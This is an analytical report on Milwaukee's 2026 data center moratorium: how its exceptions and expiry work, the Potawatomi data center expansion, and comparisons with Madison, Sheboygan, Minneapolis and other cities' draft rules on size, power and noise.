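An exception for every property in a planned development could let some projects avoid a hearing. The council may have approved older planned developments for offices without considering data centers, and the old code's "general office" category includes firms that provide data management. An owner could argue that a data center already fits the approved plan. Most plans are probably specific enough that the owner would need an amendment, with the usual hearings. The city could check whether any older plans allow offices in general terms.

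The exception has no reported size limit either, so the council could approve a hyperscale campus during the moratorium.

### How the moratorium ends

The moratorium ends one year after passage, or earlier if the council amends the zoning code to define and regulate data centers. A definition alone would not be enough, because the moratorium ordinance already contains one and would have expired as soon as it passed. A short amendment making every data center a special use would probably be enough, so the council could end the moratorium without finishing the detailed rules on noise and cooling.

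What happens if the year ends without permanent rules is less clear. In September, Jannene described the definition as applying "for purposes of the moratorium," but in October he reported that the ordinance would add it to the zoning code. If the definition expires with the moratorium, the city will have the same gap in its rules as before. If it stays in the code and no district lists data centers as a permitted use, a strict reading would forbid them everywhere except in planned developments. That would be close to a ban, which the council never voted for. The council can avoid both results by specifying in any extension what happens to the definition when the moratorium ends.

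Madison's moratorium ends early only when new rules have been adopted and have taken effect, according to the City of Madison. That wording prevents a gap of days or weeks in which neither the moratorium nor the new rules apply.

### Five cases

| Project | Can the city process it now? | Route that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital server room | Yes | Ordinary permits |
| 19,000-square-foot data center in a vacant store | No | Detailed planned development |
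| Data center on a converted downtown office floor | No | Detailed planned development |
| Expansion of an existing data center | No, though the center can keep operating | Detailed planned development, or an amendment if the site already has one |
| Hyperscale campus | No | Detailed planned development |

A hospital server room is exempt as long as it supports the hospital and is on the same property. A separate building across town that served all of a hospital group's locations would not be exempt, because computing would be the principal use of that property. If a hospital rented spare server capacity to outside clinics, its status would be less clear, and staff would have to judge which use was the principal one.

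**The vacant store** is the Midtown case. Because the site's overlay is not a planned development, the City Plan Commission's approval would no longer be enough, as it would have been in June. The Common Council would make the final decision. The exclusion is for computers that support another use on the property. AFS's computers would have served outside tenants, so they would not qualify, though a developer might argue that 19,000 square feet in a 160,000-square-foot building is not the building's primary use.

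**The downtown office floor** falls under the ban on applications to "convert" space. A Milwaukee owner who wanted to copy the Chicago conversion Jannene cited as a parallel would have to seek a site-specific zoning change to rent out a few floors. That is a lot of procedure for a small change of use, so the owner might prefer to wait out the year. If a bank with offices in the building used one floor for its own servers, that floor would be exempt.

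**How an existing data center can expand** depends on its current zoning. In an ordinary district, the owner has to ask for a new planned development. If the site already has one, the owner can ask the council to amend it. Both routes require the same public hearings and votes, but an amendment starts from a plan the council has already approved.

**A hyperscale campus** would need a detailed planned development now, and the draft permanent regulations would also require one for the largest projects. For a campus, the moratorium mostly brings forward a procedure the city already intended to adopt. The council would have to judge the campus without any data center standards in the code, which gives it a good reason to refuse or make the developer wait.

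### The Potawatomi expansion

The first known test of the moratorium came from the Forest County Potawatomi Community, a tribe that owns a data center at 3135 W. Highland Boulevard on the near west side. Its company, Data Holdings, runs the building and rents space and technology services to outside customers. *Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) reported on November 9 that the tribe has applied to build a large addition immediately west of the building.

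The company had supported the moratorium while it was pending. Ryan Brooks, its general manager, spoke in favor of the moratorium at the September 28 hearing, and the company was still defending it on October 22 in Morales (2026), *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium*. In November, Brooks told Urban Milwaukee that the expansion was in its early stages but fit "long-term planning that began several years ago." The company was therefore probably already considering an expansion when it supported the moratorium, which halts expansions.

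The company could support the moratorium and still expand, because its site already had a planned development and needed only an amendment. A competitor in an ordinary district would have to start with a new zoning change. The company also had a reason to expand. Only one of its server suites had space left, Brooks said in Focal News' *Forest County Potawatomi Plans 25% Data Center Expansion in Milwaukee* (2026). There is no evidence that the company backed the moratorium to keep competitors out, and Brooks may simply have agreed that the city needed rules for hyperscale projects.

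#### The exemption that disappeared

In September, the council's file on the moratorium included an amendment from Alderman Robert Bauman, whose district contains the data center. The amendment would have exempted the tribe's data centers on tribal land anywhere in the city. Jannene reported that by September 30 it was no longer in the file. At the zoning committee's October 6 meeting, Bauman argued that the city was "roping all data centers into one bucket."

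No one has publicly explained why the amendment disappeared, and the tribe did not respond when Urban Milwaukee asked. Losing it probably made little difference on Highland Boulevard. The addition isn't part of the site's approved plan, so the tribe would have had to ask to amend that plan even with an exemption from the moratorium. The exemption would have mattered more on other tribal land that has no planned development, where the tribe could perhaps have built a data center without any hearing.

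#### How large the addition is

Reports differ on the size of the addition the tribe wants to build. Jannene reported that the zoning application is for a 59,000-square-foot addition to the existing 46,000-square-foot building, for a total of about 105,000 square feet. Focal News reported that the building would grow from 46,000 to 59,000 square feet, an addition of 13,000.

Jannene's version is more likely to be right. He quotes from the application, gives the combined total and says the building would more than double in size. Focal News doesn't cite the application for its figure, and its own numbers work out to 28%, not the "25 percent" it reports. A resident who read only Focal News would expect an addition less than a quarter of the size in the application.

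Even the larger figure is provisional, since the company said it had not settled the size or scope, according to Focal News' *Potawatomi-Backed Data Center Eyes Expansion in Concordia Despite Milwaukee's Moratorium* (2026). A 59,000-square-foot addition would also fall just below the 60,000-square-foot limit in the draft permanent regulations if the city counted it separately from the existing building. Jannene found no evidence showing whether the tribe chose the size for that reason.

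#### What the tribe would build

The addition would stand on a lot that now holds solar panels, which would move to the roof. A 2020 zoning amendment allowed the panels and a battery system for five years while the tribe considered how to use the land. That period should have ended in 2025, so the lot may have needed a new zoning decision even without the expansion.

Brooks said the data center's purpose would not change and that "this isn't a hyperscale AI development." Focal News reported that the existing center serves about 70 private companies and is a backup site for the State of Wisconsin. Its cooling system is closed-loop, and the center uses water only for ordinary plumbing. The backup generators are indoors, which limits their noise. Brooks said the center had not lost power in 13 years, so it had never needed the generators. Operators normally test backup generators, but he did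 not say how often these run in tests.

The public statements also don't include how much electricity the addition would use. At the Midtown plan's power density, 59,000 square feet could draw about 30 megawatts. A center that rents space for ordinary business computing would probably need much less, but only the company can confirm the amount. The council could also ask for a power limit as a condition of approval, which would hold the company to its statement that it isn't planning an AI facility.

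The usual argument about tax revenue does little for this project because the land is exempt from property tax. The tribe pays the city in place of taxes, but that payment is connected with its casino. According to the application, the expansion is meant to raise revenue for the tribal government's services and programs.

#### The planned-development route

The tribe is asking the city to amend the detailed planned development for its Wgema Campus, formerly Concordia University's campus. The tribe still has to submit full plans and a written narrative. The city will publish them before the usual two hearings and council vote.

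There was still some doubt in November about how the moratorium applied. Bauman told Focal News that it doesn't cover properties with detailed planned developments. A company spokesperson was more cautious, saying the company was working with the city "to understand how the moratorium applies to the site." Bauman's reading fits the exception as Jannene described it in September, and the city has accepted the application. The remaining doubt may be about what the tribe has to submit or whether the exception also covers the later building permits.

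Online records showed the proposal had gone to the zoning committee, according to Focal News, but this step is routine and doesn't mean a vote is near. Brooks said the company was several months from having specific plans. The City of Milwaukee listed the commission's November 30 meeting without an agenda, and no outlet has reported a hearing date.

If the council approves the addition quickly, other developers will learn that the exception is a practical way to build during the moratorium. But the approval would be weak evidence of their own chances, because few of them will have a building that has operated beside houses for 13 years without a known complaint, or the support of the local alderman. They would learn more from a refusal, which would suggest that the council treats the moratorium as close to a complete halt.

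#### Whether city zoning binds tribal trust land

The United States holds the site in trust for the tribe, and local zoning generally does not apply to such land. Under an Interior Department regulation, 25 CFR 1.4, state and local zoning does not cover trust property that a tribe leases out or lets others use under an agreement, unless the Interior Secretary adopts the local rules. Federal courts have also generally held that local zoning does not apply to trust land on reservations.

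But a tribe can agree to follow a city's rules. According to Focal News, Bauman described the planned development as a form of zoning that the city negotiated with the tribe years ago. If a written agreement commits the tribe to the city's process, the city's position is much stronger, though it might still struggle to enforce the agreement in court unless the tribe had waived its immunity from lawsuits.

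The tribe went through city zoning for the solar panels in 2020 and is doing so again now, which is good evidence that it accepts the process in practice but weaker evidence that it has to follow it. The issue would become serious only if the council refused the addition and the tribe built it anyway. Both sides have reasons to avoid that, since the tribe does other business in Milwaukee and a court could limit the city's authority over all of the tribe's trust land there.

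### Madison's and Sheboygan's size thresholds

Madison and Sheboygan also halted new data centers in 2026, but only those above a certain size. Madison's council approved its moratorium on January 13, according to IB Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*. Sheboygan's moratorium passed unanimously on July 20.

| | Milwaukee | Madison | Sheboygan (May draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
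| Size covered | Any | Above 10,000 square feet | At least 10,000 square feet on one parcel |
| Server rooms for another main use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Existing data centers | Can operate but need zoning approval to expand | The halt applies to new uses | Exempt |
| Route for a large new project | Detailed planned development | None reported | None listed |
| End | One year or permanent rules, whichever is earlier | 12 months or new rules in effect, whichever is earlier | 365 days or new rules in effect, whichever is later |

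Under the "whichever is later" wording in the last entry for Sheboygan, the halt would have lasted at least a year, even if the city wrote its rules in a month, and would have continued indefinitely if the city never wrote them. The council seems to have changed this before the vote, since *Data Center Moratorium Passes Common Council* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives the length as 12 months.

The draft's exemption for "data centers already existing" is also unclear. It could let them expand freely, but the draft separately exempts repairs that don't add capacity, which would be unnecessary if existing centers were fully exempt. Milwaukee's rule on expansions is much easier to apply.

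Madison enforces its moratorium through zoning certificates. Every new use needs one before it can occupy land or a building, and the city won't issue one to a large data center, so staff have only one document to watch. The moratorium also covers "telecommunications centers", the old category under which Madison would have classified a data center. This prevents developers from avoiding the halt by using the older label. Milwaukee could have taken the same precaution with its own old categories.

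Milwaukee differs most from Madison and Sheboygan in who can build. In Milwaukee, a new data center of any size needs the council's approval, which its owner can request. In Madison and Sheboygan, a small data center can go ahead under the existing rules, while a large one apparently has to wait.

### What a moratorium without a size threshold gains and costs

If a moratorium has no size threshold, developers can't avoid it by designing projects to fit just under the limit. At the overall power density of the Midtown plan, a 10,000-square-foot data center could draw about 5 megawatts, as much as roughly 2,000 homes by the ratio quoted for the Port Washington campus. Such a facility could avoid the moratorium in Madison or Sheboygan. A developer might also keep a project under the limit by putting coolers and generators outdoors, where they may not count as floor area.

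A developer can also get around a threshold by dividing a project. Sheboygan's draft adds together all the buildings on one parcel, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by putting up several small ones side by side there, but could still spread them across two neighboring parcels. Zimmermann reported that Sheboygan council members asked whether data centers could get around the moratorium, though all of them voted for it.

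A threshold based on power avoids some of these problems, but staff then have to rely on the developer's figure for electrical capacity or find someone who can check it. Savannah set its limit at 10 megawatts and also drafted a ban on converting warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more.

Milwaukee's approach burdens small projects. A local company that wanted to rent a 3,000-square-foot suite, fill it with servers and sell space on them to other businesses would need a full set of plans, two public hearings and a council vote, the same procedure as for a hyperscale campus. Most companies of that size would probably wait a year or choose a suburb. If staff read the definition literally, a telephone or internet company that needed a small equipment building would face the same procedure, and residents could wait longer for better service.

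No one has reported a small project that the moratorium stopped. But a company planning one might never apply, so the lack of reports isn't strong evidence that the moratorium hasn't stopped any.

A city copying Milwaukee's moratorium could reduce this drawback by exempting facilities that are small in both floor area and power, for example below 5,000 square feet and 1 megawatt. Requiring both would make it much harder for a dense AI facility in a small building to qualify. Milwaukee's simpler rule is defensible for a one-year halt because staff don't have to measure anything and most small projects can wait. It would be much harder to justify if the council extended the moratorium or used the same rule in the permanent regulations.

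## Writing the permanent rules

Jannene reported after the October vote that the Department of City Development is now responsible for preparing permanent rules. Its planners start from file 260142, the zoning amendment that Dimitrijevic introduced in the spring and revised in July.

### Three sizes of data center

The draft sorts data centers by floor area, according to Urban Milwaukee:

- **Up to 20,000 square feet:** the facility needs no legislative hearing if it uses closed-loop cooling and complies with the city's noise rules.
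- **From 20,001 to 60,000 square feet:** the developer needs a special use approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals, and has to submit an engineer's report on energy and noise and a statement of how the project would benefit the community.
- **Above 60,000 square feet:** the draft prohibits the facility unless the developer wins a site-specific zoning change, with public hearings and a Common Council vote.

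Hoodline describes the smallest size as a limited use. Under Milwaukee's code, a small facility that did not meet one of the two conditions would therefore generally go to the board instead of being refused. Hoodline also says the engineer must hold a Wisconsin license and project both annual and peak energy demand. Peak demand matters more for the grid because a utility has to build for the busiest hour.

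The statement of community benefit looks like the weakest requirement. The published accounts give no standard for judging it, and a board would have trouble rejecting a project for offering too little if the code sets no minimum. The engineer's report, which covers energy and noise, is more useful, but it omits generator exhaust.

The draft treats accessory data centers differently, and other cities have drafted limits on such exceptions. Birmingham's *Data Center Ordinance Draft* (2026) bars the owner of an accessory data center from leasing it to third parties. A May draft from the City of Little Rock (2026) reclassifies an accessory data center as a major one if it needs its own substation. Milwaukee could adopt both rules. The first would stop a hospital from renting out spare servers, and the second would cover a very large facility built for a company's own use.

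### Fewer eligible sites

Dimitrijevic's July revision, Substitute B, allows data centers only on Industrial Heavy land, which cuts the number of potential sites from about 2,400 to about 600.

She wanted to avoid putting most data centers in the few council districts with the most industrial land. But removing three-quarters of the sites does not spread the rest more evenly, and heavy industrial land could easily be more concentrated than industrial land as a whole. The change also does nothing to help people who live near heavy industry, which was Melody McCurtis's objection in September.

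A minimum distance from homes would address that objection more directly. Wausau, in central Wisconsin, limits data centers to medium and heavy industrial land, and its council added a buffer of at least 200 feet from residential areas, WDEZ (2026) reported. But a rule like Wausau's would have kept out the Potawatomi data center, which stands 20 feet from houses and has drawn no known complaints.

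Substitute B would also exclude downtown, where many of Milwaukee's existing data centers are. A landlord who wanted to put one in a vacant office tower would still need a site-specific zoning change after the moratorium ended. Minneapolis, by contrast, has made the reuse of empty office and commercial buildings one aim of its new rules. In MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium* (2026), the interviewer cited reporting that an upgraded data center let one downtown building sell for eight times what it otherwise would have. One sale is weak evidence, but Council President Pérez asked Milwaukee's planners to consider this sort of fiscal benefit.

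### Three community meetings

Substitute B also requires developers to hold three community meetings together with the area's council member. The requirement responds to the complaint that residents learn about projects too late. It matters most for data centers under 20,000 square feet, which would otherwise get no public discussion.

The rule probably would not have satisfied the opponents at Midtown. AFS and the city held three open houses there in June, but speakers at the Milwaukee City Plan Commission hearing still called them inadequate because of their setting and the lack of information. The rule would work better if the developer had to publish facts such as the expected peak power, the number of generators and the name of the operator before the first meeting.

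For a small facility, the meetings would also have no formal effect, because the city would have to approve a project that met the cooling and noise conditions even if residents objected three times. The final text should also say what happens if a council member declines to schedule a meeting, since the developer might then be unable to finish the application.

### Local contracts and hiring

Milwaukee already has two rules for projects that receive at least $1 million in city subsidy. Certified small businesses must generally get contracts worth at least 25% of the project's value, and unemployed or underemployed city residents must perform at least 40% of the construction hours. Substitute B would apply both rules to every data center, subsidized or not.

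The hiring and contracting rules are meant to answer the objection that data centers bring a neighborhood few jobs. The hiring rule only partly answers it, because it covers construction work but not the permanent staff, who would have numbered about 15 at Midtown. The contracting rule could be hard to meet if "project value" includes the servers, because a small Milwaukee firm is unlikely to supply them. Excluding computer equipment from the calculation would make the 25% requirement more realistic.

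The legal basis is also less certain than for subsidized projects, whose developers can accept conditions in return for public money. The owner of an unsubsidized project is only asking to use land. Dimitrijevic made this part of the draft subject to the City Attorney's review. Madison city staff told IB Madison that any talks with data center operators about community benefits agreements would take place outside land-use planning. Milwaukee may do the same, perhaps by negotiating over hiring only when a developer asks for a site-specific zoning change.

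### Projects just under a threshold

The Midtown facility and the Potawatomi addition are each 1,000 square feet under one of the draft's thresholds, though there is no evidence that either owner chose the size to avoid a review. Once the thresholds are law, a developer can save months by designing a building of 19,900 square feet instead of 20,100.

Any threshold has this problem, and moving it only changes which projects fall just below. A city can reduce the damage by making the requirements at neighboring levels more similar. They differ greatly at the first threshold in Milwaukee's draft, where a data center above 20,000 square feet needs an engineer's report and board approval, and a smaller one needs neither. If every data center had to submit the report, the city would at least know how much power a 19,900-square-foot facility would use and how loud it would be. The report would add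 some cost to a small project, but city staff had already recommended similar studies for Midtown.

Wausau avoids a size threshold by requiring a conditional use permit for data centers generally, so the city can examine water, power, noise and light in each case. Building Advantage proposed a similar rule for Milwaukee. This approach takes small operators more time, but developers gain nothing by reducing a building's floor area.

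Another problem is that Milwaukee's draft applies its conditions to each building separately. Ten facilities of 19,000 square feet along one industrial street could all meet them without a hearing. At a Minneapolis town hall described in FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center moratorium*, Council Member Aurin Chowdhury asked about the "total cumulative impact" of smaller data centers. Madison's draft limits clustering by requiring any data center above 10,000 square feet to be at least 1,000 feet from another of that size.

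### Additions to existing buildings

The Potawatomi addition led Jannene to ask how Milwaukee would apply its thresholds to an expansion, and the answer is unclear. An addition of 59,000 square feet on ordinary industrial land would need only the board's approval if the city counted it alone, but a council vote if the city counted it with the existing building. This matters little to the tribe, whose planned development requires a council vote either way.

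How the city counts additions could matter a great deal for other owners. If it counted each one separately, an owner could build 20,000 square feet without a hearing and add another 20,000 in each of the next two years, creating a 60,000-square-foot data center that no board or elected body had reviewed.

The simplest remedy is to count the total floor area after the work is finished. Other cities' drafts also show how to stop an owner from splitting a project between buildings:

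- The City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) proposes counting multiple facilities on a contiguous site together if the same interest controls them.
- Little Rock's draft counts every floor. It also treats a data center as hyperscale if it has more than one principal building under common ownership on a parcel.
- Madison's draft caps the total size of data center buildings on each lot.

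Tucson's wording is probably the best model for Milwaukee, because it also covers an owner who buys the parcel next door. An owner could still set up a second company, but the phrase "controlling ownership interest" is broad enough to give the city a decent argument that the rule still applies.

If the rule counts the whole building, the owner of a data center already above 60,000 square feet would need a council vote even to add a storeroom. The city could exempt small additions that don't increase computing, cooling or generator capacity.

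### Floor area, power and noise

The draft uses floor area as a proxy for the effects that worry neighbors. Floor area is a poor proxy for power use, because an older facility full of ordinary business servers might use a small fraction of the 10 megawatts planned for the same amount of space at Midtown.

Floor area is not a much better measure of noise. In Aurora, Illinois, a Chicago suburb where residents have complained about data centers for years, a city presentation identified diesel backup generators and chillers as generally the loudest equipment, the Daily Herald reported. Both often stand outdoors or on a roof, where they may not count toward floor area. CyrusOne, a data center company in Aurora, has since built permanent sound walls around its generators.

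Besides setting a floor area threshold, Milwaukee's draft requires data centers to comply with the noise limits, but it doesn't require a sound study beforehand for the smallest size. The city might not discover a noise problem until the owner has installed the coolers, when refusing an occupancy permit is much harder than asking for a different design would have been earlier.

Several cities have added electrical demand to their thresholds, so that a data center moves up a level if it is large in either respect. They disagree widely about where to draw the line:

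| Draft | Level | Floor area (sq. ft.) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | Medium | 10,000 to 200,000 | 1 to 30 megawatts |
| Little Rock (May 26) | Major | Above 25,000, up to 250,000 | Above 15, up to 75 megawatts |
| Tucson | Large-scale | Above 25,000 | Above 20 megawatts |

The Midtown facility, at 19,000 square feet and 10 megawatts, would have counted as medium in Birmingham but fallen below the threshold in Tucson and in this version of Little Rock's draft. Another version of the Little Rock draft set the threshold at 5 megawatts, which would have covered the facility. A power test therefore helps only if its threshold is low enough to cover the projects a city expects. Milwaukee's planners expect mid-sized facilities, so the threshold there would probably need to be well below 10 megawatts.

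### What a Wisconsin city can regulate

A power test might conflict with state law. The City of Madison says that Wisconsin municipalities can regulate land uses, building size, lot size, lot coverage and setbacks, but not water use, energy use, energy sources, electric rates or matters covered by the state building code.

If Madison is right, Milwaukee's closed-loop cooling condition might be open to a legal challenge. The condition governs how a building's cooling system works, and its main purpose is to save water. Minneapolis officials describe a similar limit in Minnesota, where the state building code prevents cities from making their own rules for building components or systems. Milwaukee could argue that it only offers a faster route to those who install closed-loop cooling and doesn't require anyone to do so. That argument may work, but neither Madison nor Minneapolis cites a court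 decision on the point, and Milwaukee's City Attorney has not taken a public position.

A megawatt threshold has a somewhat better chance than a cap on power, because it would determine which review a project gets, not how much electricity it may use. Requiring information is safer still. Minneapolis plans to make data centers report their planned energy and water use, even though it can't control their building systems. The engineer's report in Milwaukee works the same way.

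The city could also use measurements that zoning clearly covers. It could count outdoor equipment yards as part of a data center's size, or set a minimum distance between generators and homes. A facility that uses more power usually needs more cooling and backup power, so these rules would track power use more closely than rules based on indoor floor area.

In the moratorium ordinance, the council says it wants any data center to be compatible with Milwaukee's Climate and Equity Plan, Jannene reported. In June, the City Plan Commission endorsed an update of that plan that affirms the city's commitment to job opportunities for people in economically disadvantaged neighborhoods. That commitment gives some policy support to the resident-hiring rule. The plan's climate goals are harder to write into a zoning code if, as Madison says, a city can't regulate where a data center's electricity comes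 from.

### What the planners are studying

Milwaukee's planners are working on noise, energy, water and air quality. When Bauman complained in October that the city was treating all data centers alike, Fonseca replied that her staff was examining how to distinguish between them by noise and air quality, according to Jannene.

Regulating data centers by their effects is better than sorting them by floor area, and probably better than sorting them by purpose. Bauman associated the opposition with AI facilities on large rural sites, but Madison says its zoning code can't treat a data center that supports AI models differently from one that provides private servers or cloud storage. A city can limit the sound at a property line regardless of what the computers are used for. Generator exhaust is harder to regulate because planners would first have to collect figures that no one provided during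 the public debate.

Dimitrijevic's October remarks about the uneven spread of industrial land suggest that the planners may also drop Substitute B's rule limiting data centers to Industrial Heavy land. She said the eventual rules should make sure residents know about proposed projects and understand their likely effects on water, air quality, land use and noise.

No outlet had reported a new draft by early December.

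### Madison's draft rules

Madison, which began its pause in January 2026, is about nine months ahead of Milwaukee. Its council received a proposed ordinance on November 24. Madison's draft and Milwaukee's July draft both sort data centers by floor area, but Madison's assigns each size to a different kind of district, while Milwaukee's assigns every size to the same kind.

| Floor area (sq. ft.) | Milwaukee, July draft | Madison, November draft |
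|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | Industrial Heavy, no hearing | Business and commercial districts, including downtown |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Industrial Heavy, no hearing | Most employment districts and campus districts |
| 20,001 to 50,000 | Industrial Heavy, with board approval | Most employment districts and campus districts |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | Industrial Heavy, with board approval | Industrial and airport districts, with buffers |
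| 60,001 to 75,000 | Site-specific zoning change | Industrial and airport districts, with buffers |
| Above 75,000 | Site-specific zoning change | Banned |

Madison's approach is easier on small operators and stricter on large ones. A company could put a small data center in a downtown office building, though not on the ground floor in most of the city. A 19,000-square-foot project in a business district, like Midtown's, would be too large for its location. Unlike Madison's, Milwaukee's draft would let the council approve a campus of any size.

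After public meetings this fall, Madison's staff lowered the draft's maximum size for data centers from 100,000 square feet to 75,000. For those above 50,000 square feet, they widened the buffer around homes from 300 feet to 500 and added a 300-foot buffer around other non-industrial areas.

Staff also checked the draft against the city's existing data centers. They found about 10 properties with a data center component, only three of which had one as the principal use. All of them would be legal under the new rules, and the city has received no complaints about any. Milwaukee should do the same check before it adopts an Industrial Heavy limit, since its downtown data centers would probably violate that limit.

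Madison has not solved the problem of power density. Its staff believe that the limits on size and location will also limit the mechanical equipment, so that data centers will be no louder than other buildings of similar size. This is doubtful for a building full of AI processors. At the Midtown density, a 75,000-square-foot facility would draw nearly 40 megawatts and need to remove the resulting heat. The three existing principal-use data centers are weak evidence for the staff's view because each is below 10,000 square feet. Madison also requires a noise mitigation plan before construction of any data center above 10,000 square feet, and a separate ordinance would raise fines for recurring violations. Milwaukee's draft would be better with both measures.

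Madison's Plan Commission heard comments on November 30 and will vote on January 11, 2027. The city's moratorium expires on January 24, so the council will have 13 days to act. The city warns that if the moratorium expires before the council acts, almost any type of data center could open in business areas "with very few controls in place."

### The veto in Minneapolis

The Minneapolis City Council voted 8-5 on May 21, 2026, to pass a six-month moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) reports that it applied to data centers above 350,000 square feet. The city says it covers "most" new data centers, and MPR News reported an exemption for downtown. Most likely, the 350,000-square-foot limit was part of the downtown exemption, and the moratorium covered smaller projects elsewhere.

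The council adopted permanent rules on November 12, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers*. The mayor vetoed them, and on November 20 the council failed to override the veto. By early December the moratorium had expired and the city had no new rules.

The city's account does not give the mayor's reasons. In May, Mayor Jacob Frey had said that a data center with little effect on water and energy supplies could help the city recover lost tax base, and that "we should not close ourselves off" to such options. He may have thought the ordinance too strict, but his remark came six months earlier and doesn't show which part he objected to. The council had some warning that a veto might hold, because its 8-5 majority for the moratorium was one vote short of the two-thirds needed for an override.

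The council referred a new ordinance to the planning commission on the day the override failed. The commission will hold a hearing on December 14, and the council expects to vote on December 17. If the ordinance passes then, the city will have gone only a few weeks without a moratorium or new rules. The gap may do little harm, since Minneapolis had no major data centers when it considered the pause. But a developer with a project ready could apply during those weeks, which is what a moratorium is supposed to prevent.

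### Is one year enough for Milwaukee?

Fonseca told the zoning committee in October that the city was "in a good place to get regulations in place within a year." Madison's experience suggests that this is realistic but leaves little time to spare. Its staff took eight and a half months to present a framework and more than ten to produce an ordinance. Milwaukee began its year with a full draft and eight sponsors, although the planners are now reconsidering some of the draft's main choices.

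Six months did not give Minneapolis enough time to replace its rules after a veto. The council adopted the rules with about a week left, and passing a replacement will take until at least five weeks after the first vote.

Milwaukee should therefore plan to finish before October 2027, ideally with a final vote in late July if the council keeps its usual August recess. The moratorium took nine weeks to go from the technical committee to the council, so the planners would need a finished text by late May. That gives them a little over seven months from the October 2026 vote, less time than Madison needed for its first framework. A July vote would leave September for a second attempt if the mayor vetoed the rules or asked for changes. Mayor Johnson supported the moratorium but has not publicly committed to any particular set of permanent rules.

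A substantial revision could use up that margin. The July 2026 revision delayed the expected hearing by ten weeks. The planners should settle the map before they send the text to the commission, because the map is the part most likely to require another notice.

A six-month extension, if the law allows one, would give the city until about April 2028, but the council might have to start the extension process by early August, just as it learned whether the July vote had succeeded. Madison tells its residents that an extension must be short and serve specific objectives, and that a city can't use one to wait for the state to act. By that standard, Milwaukee could justify an extension to hold another hearing on a finished draft, but would have a weaker case if it still had no draft. Charlotte, North Carolina, has already extended its moratorium and is still holding public meetings, according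 to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

If the detailed rules are late, the council could instead adopt a short version like Wausau's, with a special use review for every data center and a buffer from homes, and add standards for generators and power later. Adopting it would probably end the moratorium, so even the short version should require a sound study and a report on peak power.
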